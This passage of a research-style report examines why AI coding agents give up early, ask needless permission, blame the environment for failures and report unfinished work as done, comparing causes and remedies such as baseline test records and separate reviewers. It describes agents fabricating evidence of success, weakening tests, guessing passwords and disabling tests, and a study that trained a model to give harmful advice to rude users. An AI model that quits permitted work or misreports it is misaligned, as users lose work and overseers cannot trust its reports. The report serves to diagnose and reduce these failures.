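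The discussion was about a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, Laurenzo analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. Incidents in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March 2026 to about ten a day. The blog vibecodehq describes a script that detected these incidents by searching for phrases such as "pre-existing issue", "good stopping point" and "continue in a new session". The script found 173 in the 17 days after March 8.

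Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced users' complaints to three changes in its products.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that removed earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
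| An instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final response | April 16 to April 20 | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting was in force during the 17 days the script covered. Laurenzo had linked the decline to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that this setting affected only the display. None of the three changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. This is the best evidence for the harness as a cause, since a model's pretraining text cannot change from week to week.

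It is still evidence about what triggers the behaviour. A model that reasons less might fall back on habits from pretraining, including forum habits. The script's count also has weaknesses. It came from one team, it would have included justified uses of the phrases, and the team may have been doing different work before March 8.

### Text from software workplaces

The phrases in the AMD script sound more like a code review than a help forum. Software teams often decide that a problem is outside the scope of a change and record it for later. This is usually sensible, because small changes are easier to review and somebody will probably return to the problem. An assistant could have learned to do this from issue trackers and code reviews, then done it when nobody had agreed to postpone anything.

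This would explain deferrals like those in the O'Reilly account, where no series of fixes had failed. But this explanation is hard to separate from the claim about forums, because both trace the habit to pretraining text, and a GitHub issue can be both a support thread and a work plan.

When work is left unfinished, a forum helper tends to refer the asker to a vendor or another site and may suspect the asker's machine, whereas a software team tends to create a ticket for a later release and may suspect older code. Researchers could count how often agents hand off unfinished work in each of these ways, though no known study has done so.

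### Mirroring a frustrated user

If a user writes "this is hopeless, nothing works", the assistant might adopt the same tone and start looking for a way out of the task. People adapt to each other's language, and *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether models do too. The researchers took conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had a model replace one of the speakers after at least five turns. They then compared the model's replies with the original human ones and with replies from random conversations. They tested 16 models, half of them base models and half post-trained versions.

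One measure compared the lengths a and b of two consecutive turns:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

One measure compared the lengths of a message and its reply, so an 8-word reply to a 12-word message scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Other measures compared names, common function words such as pronouns and articles, and the share of words that were new. The models usually matched the previous speaker better than a random reply did. They often matched more closely than the human's reply did, in 62.5% of comparisons for length and 79.2% for reuse of words. Base models generally adapted more than post-trained ones, although post-trained models repeated more names.

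The study gives mirroring some support, but it measured style, not mood. A model can copy a user's short sentences without copying the user's wish to stop. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, Gemma's responses became distressed even after calm, neutral rejections, so user frustration wasn't necessary. In an agentic session, most new text comes from tools or from the model itself. Half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained only one request, so the model saw little of the user's later mood. Blevins and colleagues found that, on most measures, models matched earlier turns by the speaker they were playing more closely than turns by the other speaker. An assistant's own first excuse may therefore affect its later wording more than an angry user does.

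### Mistakes and correct diagnoses

An agent may also blame the wrong cause because it can't find the right one. Zhao and colleagues attributed 32.8% of decisive errors to missing knowledge or skill. In another 57.9%, the agent misused available information, for example by acting on an assumption it hadn't checked. The median decisive error came at step 7, but visible signs of failure typically appeared around step 16. An excuse at step 20 may therefore result from a mistake near the beginning. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) explains that a wrong hypothesis affects which files an agent inspects and which edits seem plausible, so later steps may reinforce the mistake.

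Such an agent may be sincere. In *AgentSZZ* (2026), an agent had to identify the change that first introduced a bug, which is close to the judgement an assistant makes when it calls a failure pre-existing. The researchers examined 50 cases the agent got wrong. In 24, it had chosen a plausible nearby change without tracing the bug back to its origin. It had expressed high confidence in 40 of the 50.

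Lack of ability could even produce bad behaviour that appears only late in a session. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. The fabrication may come late only because runs take time to go wrong, though it could look like a habit that long sessions bring out.

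Sometimes an agent blames the environment because the environment is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a broken dependency, outdated test data, wrong permissions or an unpredictable test can make correct work look faulty. A study that counted every mention of the environment as an excuse would misclassify correct diagnoses.

### What each cause predicts

The table sets out what should happen if each cause acted alone. These are rough predictions, and most real sessions will mix several causes.

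| Cause | Base models | Different developers' assistants | Early and late steps | Forum-like or neutral wording | Less forum text in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum habits | Habit present | Shared, unless post-training removes it | More after failed fixes | More with forum-like wording | Less of the habit |
| Rewards | Little or none | Varies with training | More when success seems unlikely | Little difference | No change |
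| Limited budget | Weak | Varies with training | More near the supposed limit | Little difference | No change |
| Harness instructions | Only if given them | Varies with the harness | At any step | Little difference | No change |
| Workplace text | Habit present | Shared, unless post-training removes it | Whenever postponing seems normal | More with code-review wording | Little change |
| Mirroring | Stronger than in assistants | Mostly shared | After the user becomes frustrated | Follows the user's tone | Little change |
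| Lack of ability | More failures | Less in abler models | More on harder tasks | Little difference | Little change |
| Correct diagnosis | Rarer | More in abler models | Whenever the setup is faulty | No difference | No change |

Researchers could try to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by having a base model and the assistant made from it continue the same written record. The shared record is needed because base models make more mistakes and can't reliably operate tools. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training consistently made models' responses less like people's, so a habit copied from people should usually be stronger in the base model. If a habit is stronger in the assistant, that would suggest that rewards during post-training caused it.

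Researchers could also look for the habit during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of internal activity for character traits very early in pretraining, and those patterns could still steer the model's behaviour after post-training. A similar pattern for deflection would show that the trait began in pretraining, but not whether the model learned it from forums, emails or novels. Distinguishing forum habits from all the other causes requires changing the forum text itself (the last column of the table).

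### What differences between developers can show

Assistants from different developers are easy to tell apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new replies with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words in every reply lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so most of the clues were in the choice of words.

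That result doesn't show that the assistants have different habits. Suppose two assistants each deflect in 20% of failing sessions, but one writes "best left for a follow-up" and the other writes "outside the scope of this task". A classifier could tell them apart perfectly by these phrases, although they deflect equally often. To compare habits, researchers would have to count each assistant's deflections on the same tasks in the same harness.

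Even a real difference in habits could have many causes. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the order of the data. A classifier could still tell the models apart somewhat better than chance. The table compares this result with those from Sun and colleagues.

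| Models compared | Accuracy | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial assistants | 97.1% | 20% | Sun and colleagues |
| Four open base models | 87.3% | 25% | Sun and colleagues |
| Two base models tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% | 50% | Sun and colleagues |
| Two copies of one base model, each tuned on a different assistant's replies | 98.9% | 50% | Sun and colleagues |
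| Three base models with different random seeds | 46.1% | 33.3% | Suzuki and colleagues |

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that models trained on the same data in the same order still retain traces of their random starting parameters. A small difference between two developers' assistants could therefore be due to chance in training.

A large gap would be more informative. If one developer's agents deflected in 30% of failing sessions and another's in 2%, shared forum text could not explain the gap by itself, though it could have given both developers' agents a habit that the second developer then removed. If all the assistants deflected about equally often, the cause could be forum text, workplace text or similar rewards, or the assistants could have learned from one another. Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT when Grok was not among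 its options. Such resemblance has several possible causes, but the tuning experiments show that one model can pick up another's style by training on its replies.

A better comparison would train several base models on each of several sets of tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for a "90% survival rate" over a "10% mortality rate". They trained all four combinations of two base models and two sets of tuning data, using three random seeds for each. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. The style differences in the table, by contrast, depended heavily on tuning data. Applying this method to deflection would show whether it depends more on pretraining, as the biases did, or on tuning data, as style did. Even if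 it depended more on pretraining, forums would be only one possible source, because the two base models would differ in far more than their forum text.

### How to measure false blame

To measure setup-blaming, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. Suppose the environment caused 30 of an agent's 100 failures. The agent blames the environment for 45 of the 100 and is right in 25 of those cases.

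| | Environment at fault | Something else at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blames the environment | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Agent doesn't blame it | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The agent wrongly blamed the environment for 20 of the 70 failures that the environment didn't cause, a false-blame rate of about 29%. Only these 70 count, because blaming the environment for the others would be correct. The agent also missed 5 of the 30 real environment faults, which matters because an agent could reach a false-blame rate of zero by never suspecting the environment.

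Another possible measure, the share of accusations that are wrong (here 20 out of 45, or 44%), depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent's habits. If the environment caused only 10 of the 100 failures and the agent behaved in the same way, it would make about 8 correct accusations and 26 wrong ones, so about three-quarters would be wrong.

Researchers could create such failures by taking tasks with a known working solution and planting a single fault in each copy. The date filter from the invented session could fail because the machine is set to the wrong time zone, or because the code ignores time zones. If both faults produce the same error message, the agent has to investigate to tell them apart. The researchers can confirm each cause by running the known solution in both the altered environment and a clean one. If it fails only in the altered one, the environment is at fault.

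A study should also record what evidence the agent had each time it blamed the setup. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes checking the individual claims in coding agents' reasoning, which is a better approach than giving each session one label. Suppose the agent ran no check before 10 of its 25 correct accusations. Those lucky guesses also count as setup-blaming, so the study should report them, but separately from the 20 wrong accusations.

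With the assistant wrongly blaming the environment in 20 of 70 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 19% to 40%, so the estimate is rough. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% early in a session to 30% late, a study would need about 290 failures not caused by the environment at each stage.

### Changing one thing in a session

With such tasks, researchers could test what sets the habits off:

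1. Choose faults that the agent can usually fix in a fresh session, so that lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.
2. Prepare histories with no failed fixes, three failed fixes and twelve failed fixes, then present the same new fault after each.
3. For comparison, prepare equally long histories in which the earlier fixes worked.
4. In separate copies, change the user's tone, the stated budget, the harness's rule about stopping, or the wording of the history, and leave everything else alone.
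5. Have graders who don't know which version they are reading record giving up, deflection and false blame.

If failures matter more than length, the agent should deflect more after twelve failed fixes than after the same amount of successful work. If the agent is mirroring the user's tone, it should deflect more with an angry user than with a calm one. If it is trying to save tokens, telling it that it has a larger token budget should make it deflect less.

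The wording test could compare two histories with the same commands and results, one written like a support thread ("tried that, still broken") and the other as a plain log. More deflection after the support thread would support the explanation that the model inherited forum habits. But informal wording might also make the model predict replies from a less competent helper, so a third version should use equally informal messages between colleagues at work.

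These tests would cost far less than pretraining new models, and outsiders could run them on commercial assistants. They would show what triggers a habit, but not where the model learned it.

### Matched pretraining runs

To find the origin, researchers would have to change the forum text itself:

1. Collect public support threads and read how each one ended, since a missing "accepted" mark isn't enough to go on.
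2. Build three corpora of equal size. The first keeps every thread. The second replaces unsolved threads with solved ones from the same sites and on similar subjects. The third keeps every forum thread but replaces workplace discussions that postpone work.
3. Train models on each corpus with the same settings, using at least three random seeds.
4. Give all the models the same post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, and save a copy after every stage.
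5. Test every copy on unfinished support threads, then test the post-trained ones on planted faults early and late in long sessions.

If the claim is right, models trained without unsolved forum threads should deflect less, and the difference should remain after post-training and grow late in a session. If the difference disappeared after post-training, that would mean models learn the habit from forums but post-training removes it. If the workplace corpus affected deflection more than the forum threads did, issue trackers would be the better explanation.

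No known study has made this comparison. Tice and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they varied text about AI rather than forum text. Soldaini and colleagues varied whether Reddit comments stayed in their threads, but they measured knowledge and common sense rather than habits. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained only one of two otherwise matched OLMo 2 models on certain documents, then gave both the same post-training. About nine-tenths of the difference between them remained, but this was a difference in signs that a model had been trained on a document, so it doesn't show that a habit would last equally well.

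Training models on three corpora with three seeds each would take about 180,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, because it would need nine runs and each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours. Models of that size, with about 7 billion parameters, might also fail so many long tasks that lack of ability would hide any difference in habits. Changing only the last part of pretraining would take less computing time and allow a larger model, but it would miss whatever the model had already learned from forums.

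If models trained without unsolved threads still deflected, they might have learned to do so from emails or manuals. That would show that forums aren't necessary for the habit, but forums could still contribute to it in ordinary training. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing documents about a particular fact did not always stop a model from learning it, and deflection appears in many more places than a typical fact does.

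### The closest experiment so far

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested one part of the claim, that an assistant can pick up behaviour from human helpers. The researchers trained an existing assistant, Kimi-K2.6, on 8,000 short stories in which one person asked another for help. Half the helpers were kind and half were dismissive. In half of each group's stories, the asker told the helper not to do something. The kind helpers then started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows, and a second version swapped the animals. Ordinary assistants don't do this, so the researchers could tell which characters the model had learned from.

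In ordinary chats on other subjects, the assistant copied the kind helpers' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' quirk about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive helpers' quirk. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and the character it was playing affected which one appeared. If forum habits work the same way, assistants should inherit more from polite volunteers who run out of ideas than from rude ones.

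Another experiment in the study trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In just 100 of them, a helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without training on these stories, it did so in 0.3% of conversations with a rude user. The claim about forums depends on a similar effect, in which a model learns from a small part of its training text what tends to follow failed fixes.

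These stories differ from forum threads in important ways. The models were trained on the stories after post-training, with no later training to remove what they had learned, and the stories were all very similar. Models are trained on forum threads before post-training, and the threads are mixed with trillions of tokens of other text. The test conversations were also short and involved no long tasks with tools.

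The same method could test forum threads more directly. Researchers could write threads in which helpers suggest three fixes that fail and then refer the asker to an invented office, say the Marlow Desk. They would train a model on these threads before post-training, then give the finished agent a task on which three fixes fail. If it recommended the Marlow Desk, the name could only have come from the threads. They would train a second model on threads that mention the office just as often but at random points. If only the first model recommended the office mainly after a third failure, it would have learned the order of the steps as well as the name. This would show that a forum habit can reach an agent, but not how much of today's deflection began that way.

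## What reduces the behaviour?

Developers can make agents less likely to stop early without knowing where the habit came from. Removing failed attempts from the context has the largest measured effect, though so far only in web search. Review by a separate model improves coding results at modest extra cost. No known study has measured a remedy for agents blaming the setup, but recording test results before the first edit makes many of these claims easy to check. The main drawback is that agents that give up less often also spend longer on tasks they can't finish.

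### Training a model not to give up

*Lost in Context*, an MIT study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to train the habit away. It defines context anxiety as a model's worry that it can't finish a task within its token limit when it has enough tokens to do so. Six models had to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which involve moving a stack of disks between pegs, and write out every move. The shortest solution takes 127 moves with 7 disks and 4,095 with 12. Another model searched their reasoning for statements such as "the answer will be too long to write out".

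In the study, a failure counted as anxiety if the model abandoned the puzzle and said it lacked the tokens, and as lack of ability if the model tried and got the puzzle wrong. By this measure, anxiety caused 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 42% of Kimi K2 Thinking's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, answers that expressed anxiety were correct about 15 percentage points less often than other answers, which suggests that models were failing puzzles they could have solved.

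The models also estimated how many tokens their solutions had used. Those that had expressed anxiety overestimated by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. The researchers think such overestimates make models quit, but the models gave these figures after answering, so the study doesn't establish that.

Some of the worry was justified. By the paper's figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution would take roughly 102,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 that the Claude models could write. An eight-disk solution would take only about 6,400. The detector also wrongly flagged about 21% of the reasoning that human readers considered free of anxiety.

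To change the behaviour, the researchers collected correct solutions from several models and discarded those whose reasoning expressed anxiety. They then fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the reasoning in the rest. They trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks, then tested it on odd numbers and on a different puzzle, finding the shortest path through a grid. For comparison, they trained another model on all the correct solutions.

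| Puzzle | Before training | Trained on solutions without anxiety | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Training roughly halved the rate of anxiety, from 28% to 12% on five disks and from 63% to 34% on seven. The gains in accuracy were mostly small. If each size had 30 problems, as in the main test, the trained model solved two more five-disk puzzles and one more seven-disk puzzle. It did much better on the small grid, but so did the comparison model. The comparison model's drop on five disks suggests that correct solutions can still teach a model to express self-doubt.

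The trained model also wrote up to 38,000 tokens on puzzles it still got wrong. The trigger was a long answer, with no failed fixes and no tools, so the result may not apply to an agent whose tests keep failing.

### Clearing failed attempts from the context

Xia, Wang and colleagues studied four open models that answered difficult questions by searching (*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, 2026). The models often gave up, or gave wrong answers they doubted, long before their context was full. Among sessions of similar length, those with more failed steps generally ended this way more often. This fits the idea that failures accumulate, although harder questions could cause both the failed steps and the giving up.

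Telling the models to keep searching hardly helped. With up to two such prompts, GLM-4.7's rate of these endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% on one set of questions. Changing what the model could see helped much more, as these results for Qwen3.5 on the same questions show.

| What the model could see | Correct | Gave up or doubted a wrong answer | No answer before the limit | Average tool calls |
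|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Tool results from the last three turns only | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| All but the latest tool result cleared at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| History summarised at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

Summaries almost eliminated giving up, but most of those sessions then ran until they hit a limit. The rate of giving up fell by 51 percentage points, while the rate of correct answers rose by only about 12. So the model would have failed to answer many of the questions it gave up on even if it had kept working until the limit.

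A harness clears old tool results by keeping the latest few turns in full, removing older command output and saving any facts the agent will need to a file. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that clearing combined with a tool for saving notes improved it by 39%. It does not report how often agents gave up.

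*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found that compaction raised the success rate in long coding sessions from 41.2% to 52.9%, but the gain vanished when sessions had a 45-minute limit. Clearing context can also remove earlier output that the agent still needs. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents passed their first check 84.5% of the time when that output was still in the context and 77.2% when it was gone. Later attempts nearly closed the gap, but agents without the output needed about twice as many extra checks.

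### Starting a fresh session with a written handover

A more drastic measure is to end the session and give a new one only a written account of the work:

1. Write a specification and split it into pieces that each fit in one session.
2. Keep a list of features in a file, with a mark showing whether each one passes its tests.
3. Record progress in a second file, including failed attempts, their exact errors and the work that remains.
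4. Save the code in a version-control system such as Git, with a script that starts the program.
5. Start a new session that reads these files instead of the old conversation.

AI Engineer (2026) describes most of these files as part of a method from Anthropic, and Code with Andrea, a programming site, recommends a new session for each piece of work. The evidence for this measure is practitioners' experience. Anthropic found that full resets stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, but compaction was not enough. The next model it tested, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". Developers should therefore retest such measures whenever they change models.

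A bad handover can make an agent lose the plan that the handover was meant to preserve. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined a session in which an agent had found a way to clean up text copied from a terminal program, but had written no code when its context filled. They restarted the session repeatedly from that point. Without compaction, the agent kept its plan in all 15 runs. It kept the plan in only 13 of 35 runs with the harness's default summary, and in 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method, which preserved the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word.

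Most of the runs that dropped the plan ended with the agent wrongly believing that the plan couldn't be carried out. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the session with a default summary, it dropped the plan in all 20 runs. Every summary had described the work as a finished investigation that found no solution. These results show that one bad summary can lead an agent to wrongly declare a task impossible. They don't show how common the problem is, because Woolford and Suzuki chose this session knowing that compaction had already derailed it.

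### Refusing to accept unfinished work

An agent's assurance that it has finished is poor evidence that it has. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer then hit a database error when using the feature. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these, the agent had found a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its work, such as pre-existing behaviour. All three runs failed the final grading on the item the agent had dismissed.

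In a strict completion check, the harness runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish. If any required test fails, the harness returns the output and the session continues. The harness should use a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit; otherwise, the agent may weaken the tests to pass. No known study has measured how such a check affects the three habits.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler versions with seven models on two sets of coding tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows gains in percentage points of tasks solved, and a cost of 1.00 means no change.

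| Measure | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to verify the work | 3.3 | 1.08 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| Message rejecting completion (three versions) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Review by a separate model (four versions) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The separate reviewer worked well partly because it tried cases the agent had overlooked. In one task it found that a search pattern missed any date that came before an internet address, and the agent then fixed the pattern. Asking agents to recheck their own work sometimes did harm. One agent tested a deployment by publishing trial content, left the content in place and failed the task.

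Reviewing agents can also rationalise away the problems they find. Anthropic reports that its early reviewing agents found real problems, decided they didn't matter, and approved the work. Several rounds of adjustment made the agents stricter. In one project to build a game-making program, a harness with a planner and a reviewer cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

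Many agents already work too long after solving a task. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version, and that later edits sometimes broke it. Developers also can't rely on asking the agent whether it has finished. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), an agent that had just passed its own test agreed to submit its work in only 6–7% of cases. When it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests 61–72% of the time. A simple rule that counted passing tests did better than the agent's judgement.

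### Recording test results before any change

When an agent calls a failure "pre-existing", a baseline record lets the harness check the claim:

1. Run the full test suite before the agent edits anything, and save the names and error messages of the tests that fail.
2. Run those tests again to find any that pass and fail unpredictably.
3. Record the version of the code, the libraries and the settings.
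4. Run the same suite in the same environment when the agent tries to finish, and compare the results.

Tests that fail after the agent's changes but didn't fail before are new failures, and the agent can't call them pre-existing without further evidence. If a test failed both times, its error messages may still show that the cause has changed. In a project with several stages, the harness should also keep the first record of failing tests, because a later one may include the agent's own mistakes.

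Running the full test suite matters because a check limited to the new feature can miss damage to older behaviour. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which grades agents by a similar comparison, found that in 38.5% of first failures, every test of the new feature passed and only older behaviour had broken.

Recording the baseline after editing the code is riskier than recording it first. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that tried to remove its own edits temporarily to test the original code. Its command removed the edits but failed before running any tests, and the agent had to restore its work from backups.

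Developers can check a claim about the environment by running the same code in a second, clean environment to see whether it still fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this differential testing. No known study has measured whether baseline records reduce false blame. Such records could be useful, though, because the agents that Wang and colleagues tested rarely checked the original code before dismissing a failure.

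### Letting agents stop when they should

If a harness never accepts an unfinished task, an agent that is really blocked has no way to end the run. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for requesting human help, with a form for the obstacle, the evidence and the attempts so far. When the obstacle was permanent, the share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which agents tried something unacceptable, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, after seeing enough evidence that they were blocked fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Pressure to finish had apparently caused much of this behaviour.

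The tool also made it easier to stop too soon. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary obstacles fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although this drop could be due to chance. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) describes leaving an agent to work overnight, only to find in the morning that it had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch of the code and was still waiting for an answer. A request for help should therefore show that the agent is blocked and has tried the obvious fixes.

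Almost all justified requests named the obstacle, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already done or tested. A harness could require those details before it accepts a request.

For a model that rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that reminded it of the evidence it had collected. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When the researchers then removed the obstacle, the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, while the completion rate on unobstructed tasks barely changed. The reminder worked where Xia and colleagues' prompts to continue had not, perhaps because it pointed to specific evidence.

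### What else training could change

Developers could train models on long tasks in which several fixes fail before the agent finds the cause. The results of *Lost in Context* suggest removing examples in which the agent succeeds but makes unfounded excuses. The training set should also include tasks that the agent should end by asking for help, or the model may learn never to stop.

Rewards could also favour accurate blame. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly blaming the environment, loses c points for blaming it wrongly and earns nothing for making no accusation. If it puts the chance of an environment fault at p, an accusation earns

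p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With c set at 3, the agent should be at least 75% sure. If c is too high, agents will learn to keep quiet about real faults. Tasks with planted faults could supply the correct answers, but the reward would also have to require a check, so that lucky guesses earn nothing. *ANTE*, which trains coding agents on verified beliefs, is a possible starting point, and Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for persisting only while progress is possible.

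Changing the forum text is the least tested option. Developers could remove unsolved threads from pretraining, or label each thread as solved or unsolved so that a model learns to associate deflection with the unsolved label. Both approaches would need better information about which threads were solved than accepted-answer marks provide. Removal would also discard good diagnostic questions and might backfire, as the 4chan experiment suggests.

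### Why a successful fix may not reveal the cause

If an agent deflects after twelve failed fixes and a fresh session then solves the problem, the restart doesn't show why the agent deflected. It removed the failed fixes, the agent's earlier excuses and any sign that its budget was running out, so it would help whether the agent was imitating help forums, copying its own excuses or saving tokens. It might also help an agent that had committed to a wrong idea early on.

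Other remedies leave the cause of a habit just as unclear. Cognition's larger context window and the closing rule in the O'Reilly account seemed to work, but both changed the conditions in which a habit appeared. Activation capping and training against self-copying act on the model itself, yet they could suppress a habit from any source. Early wrapping-up disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't identify a cause either, because a new model may differ from the old one in both pretraining and post-training.
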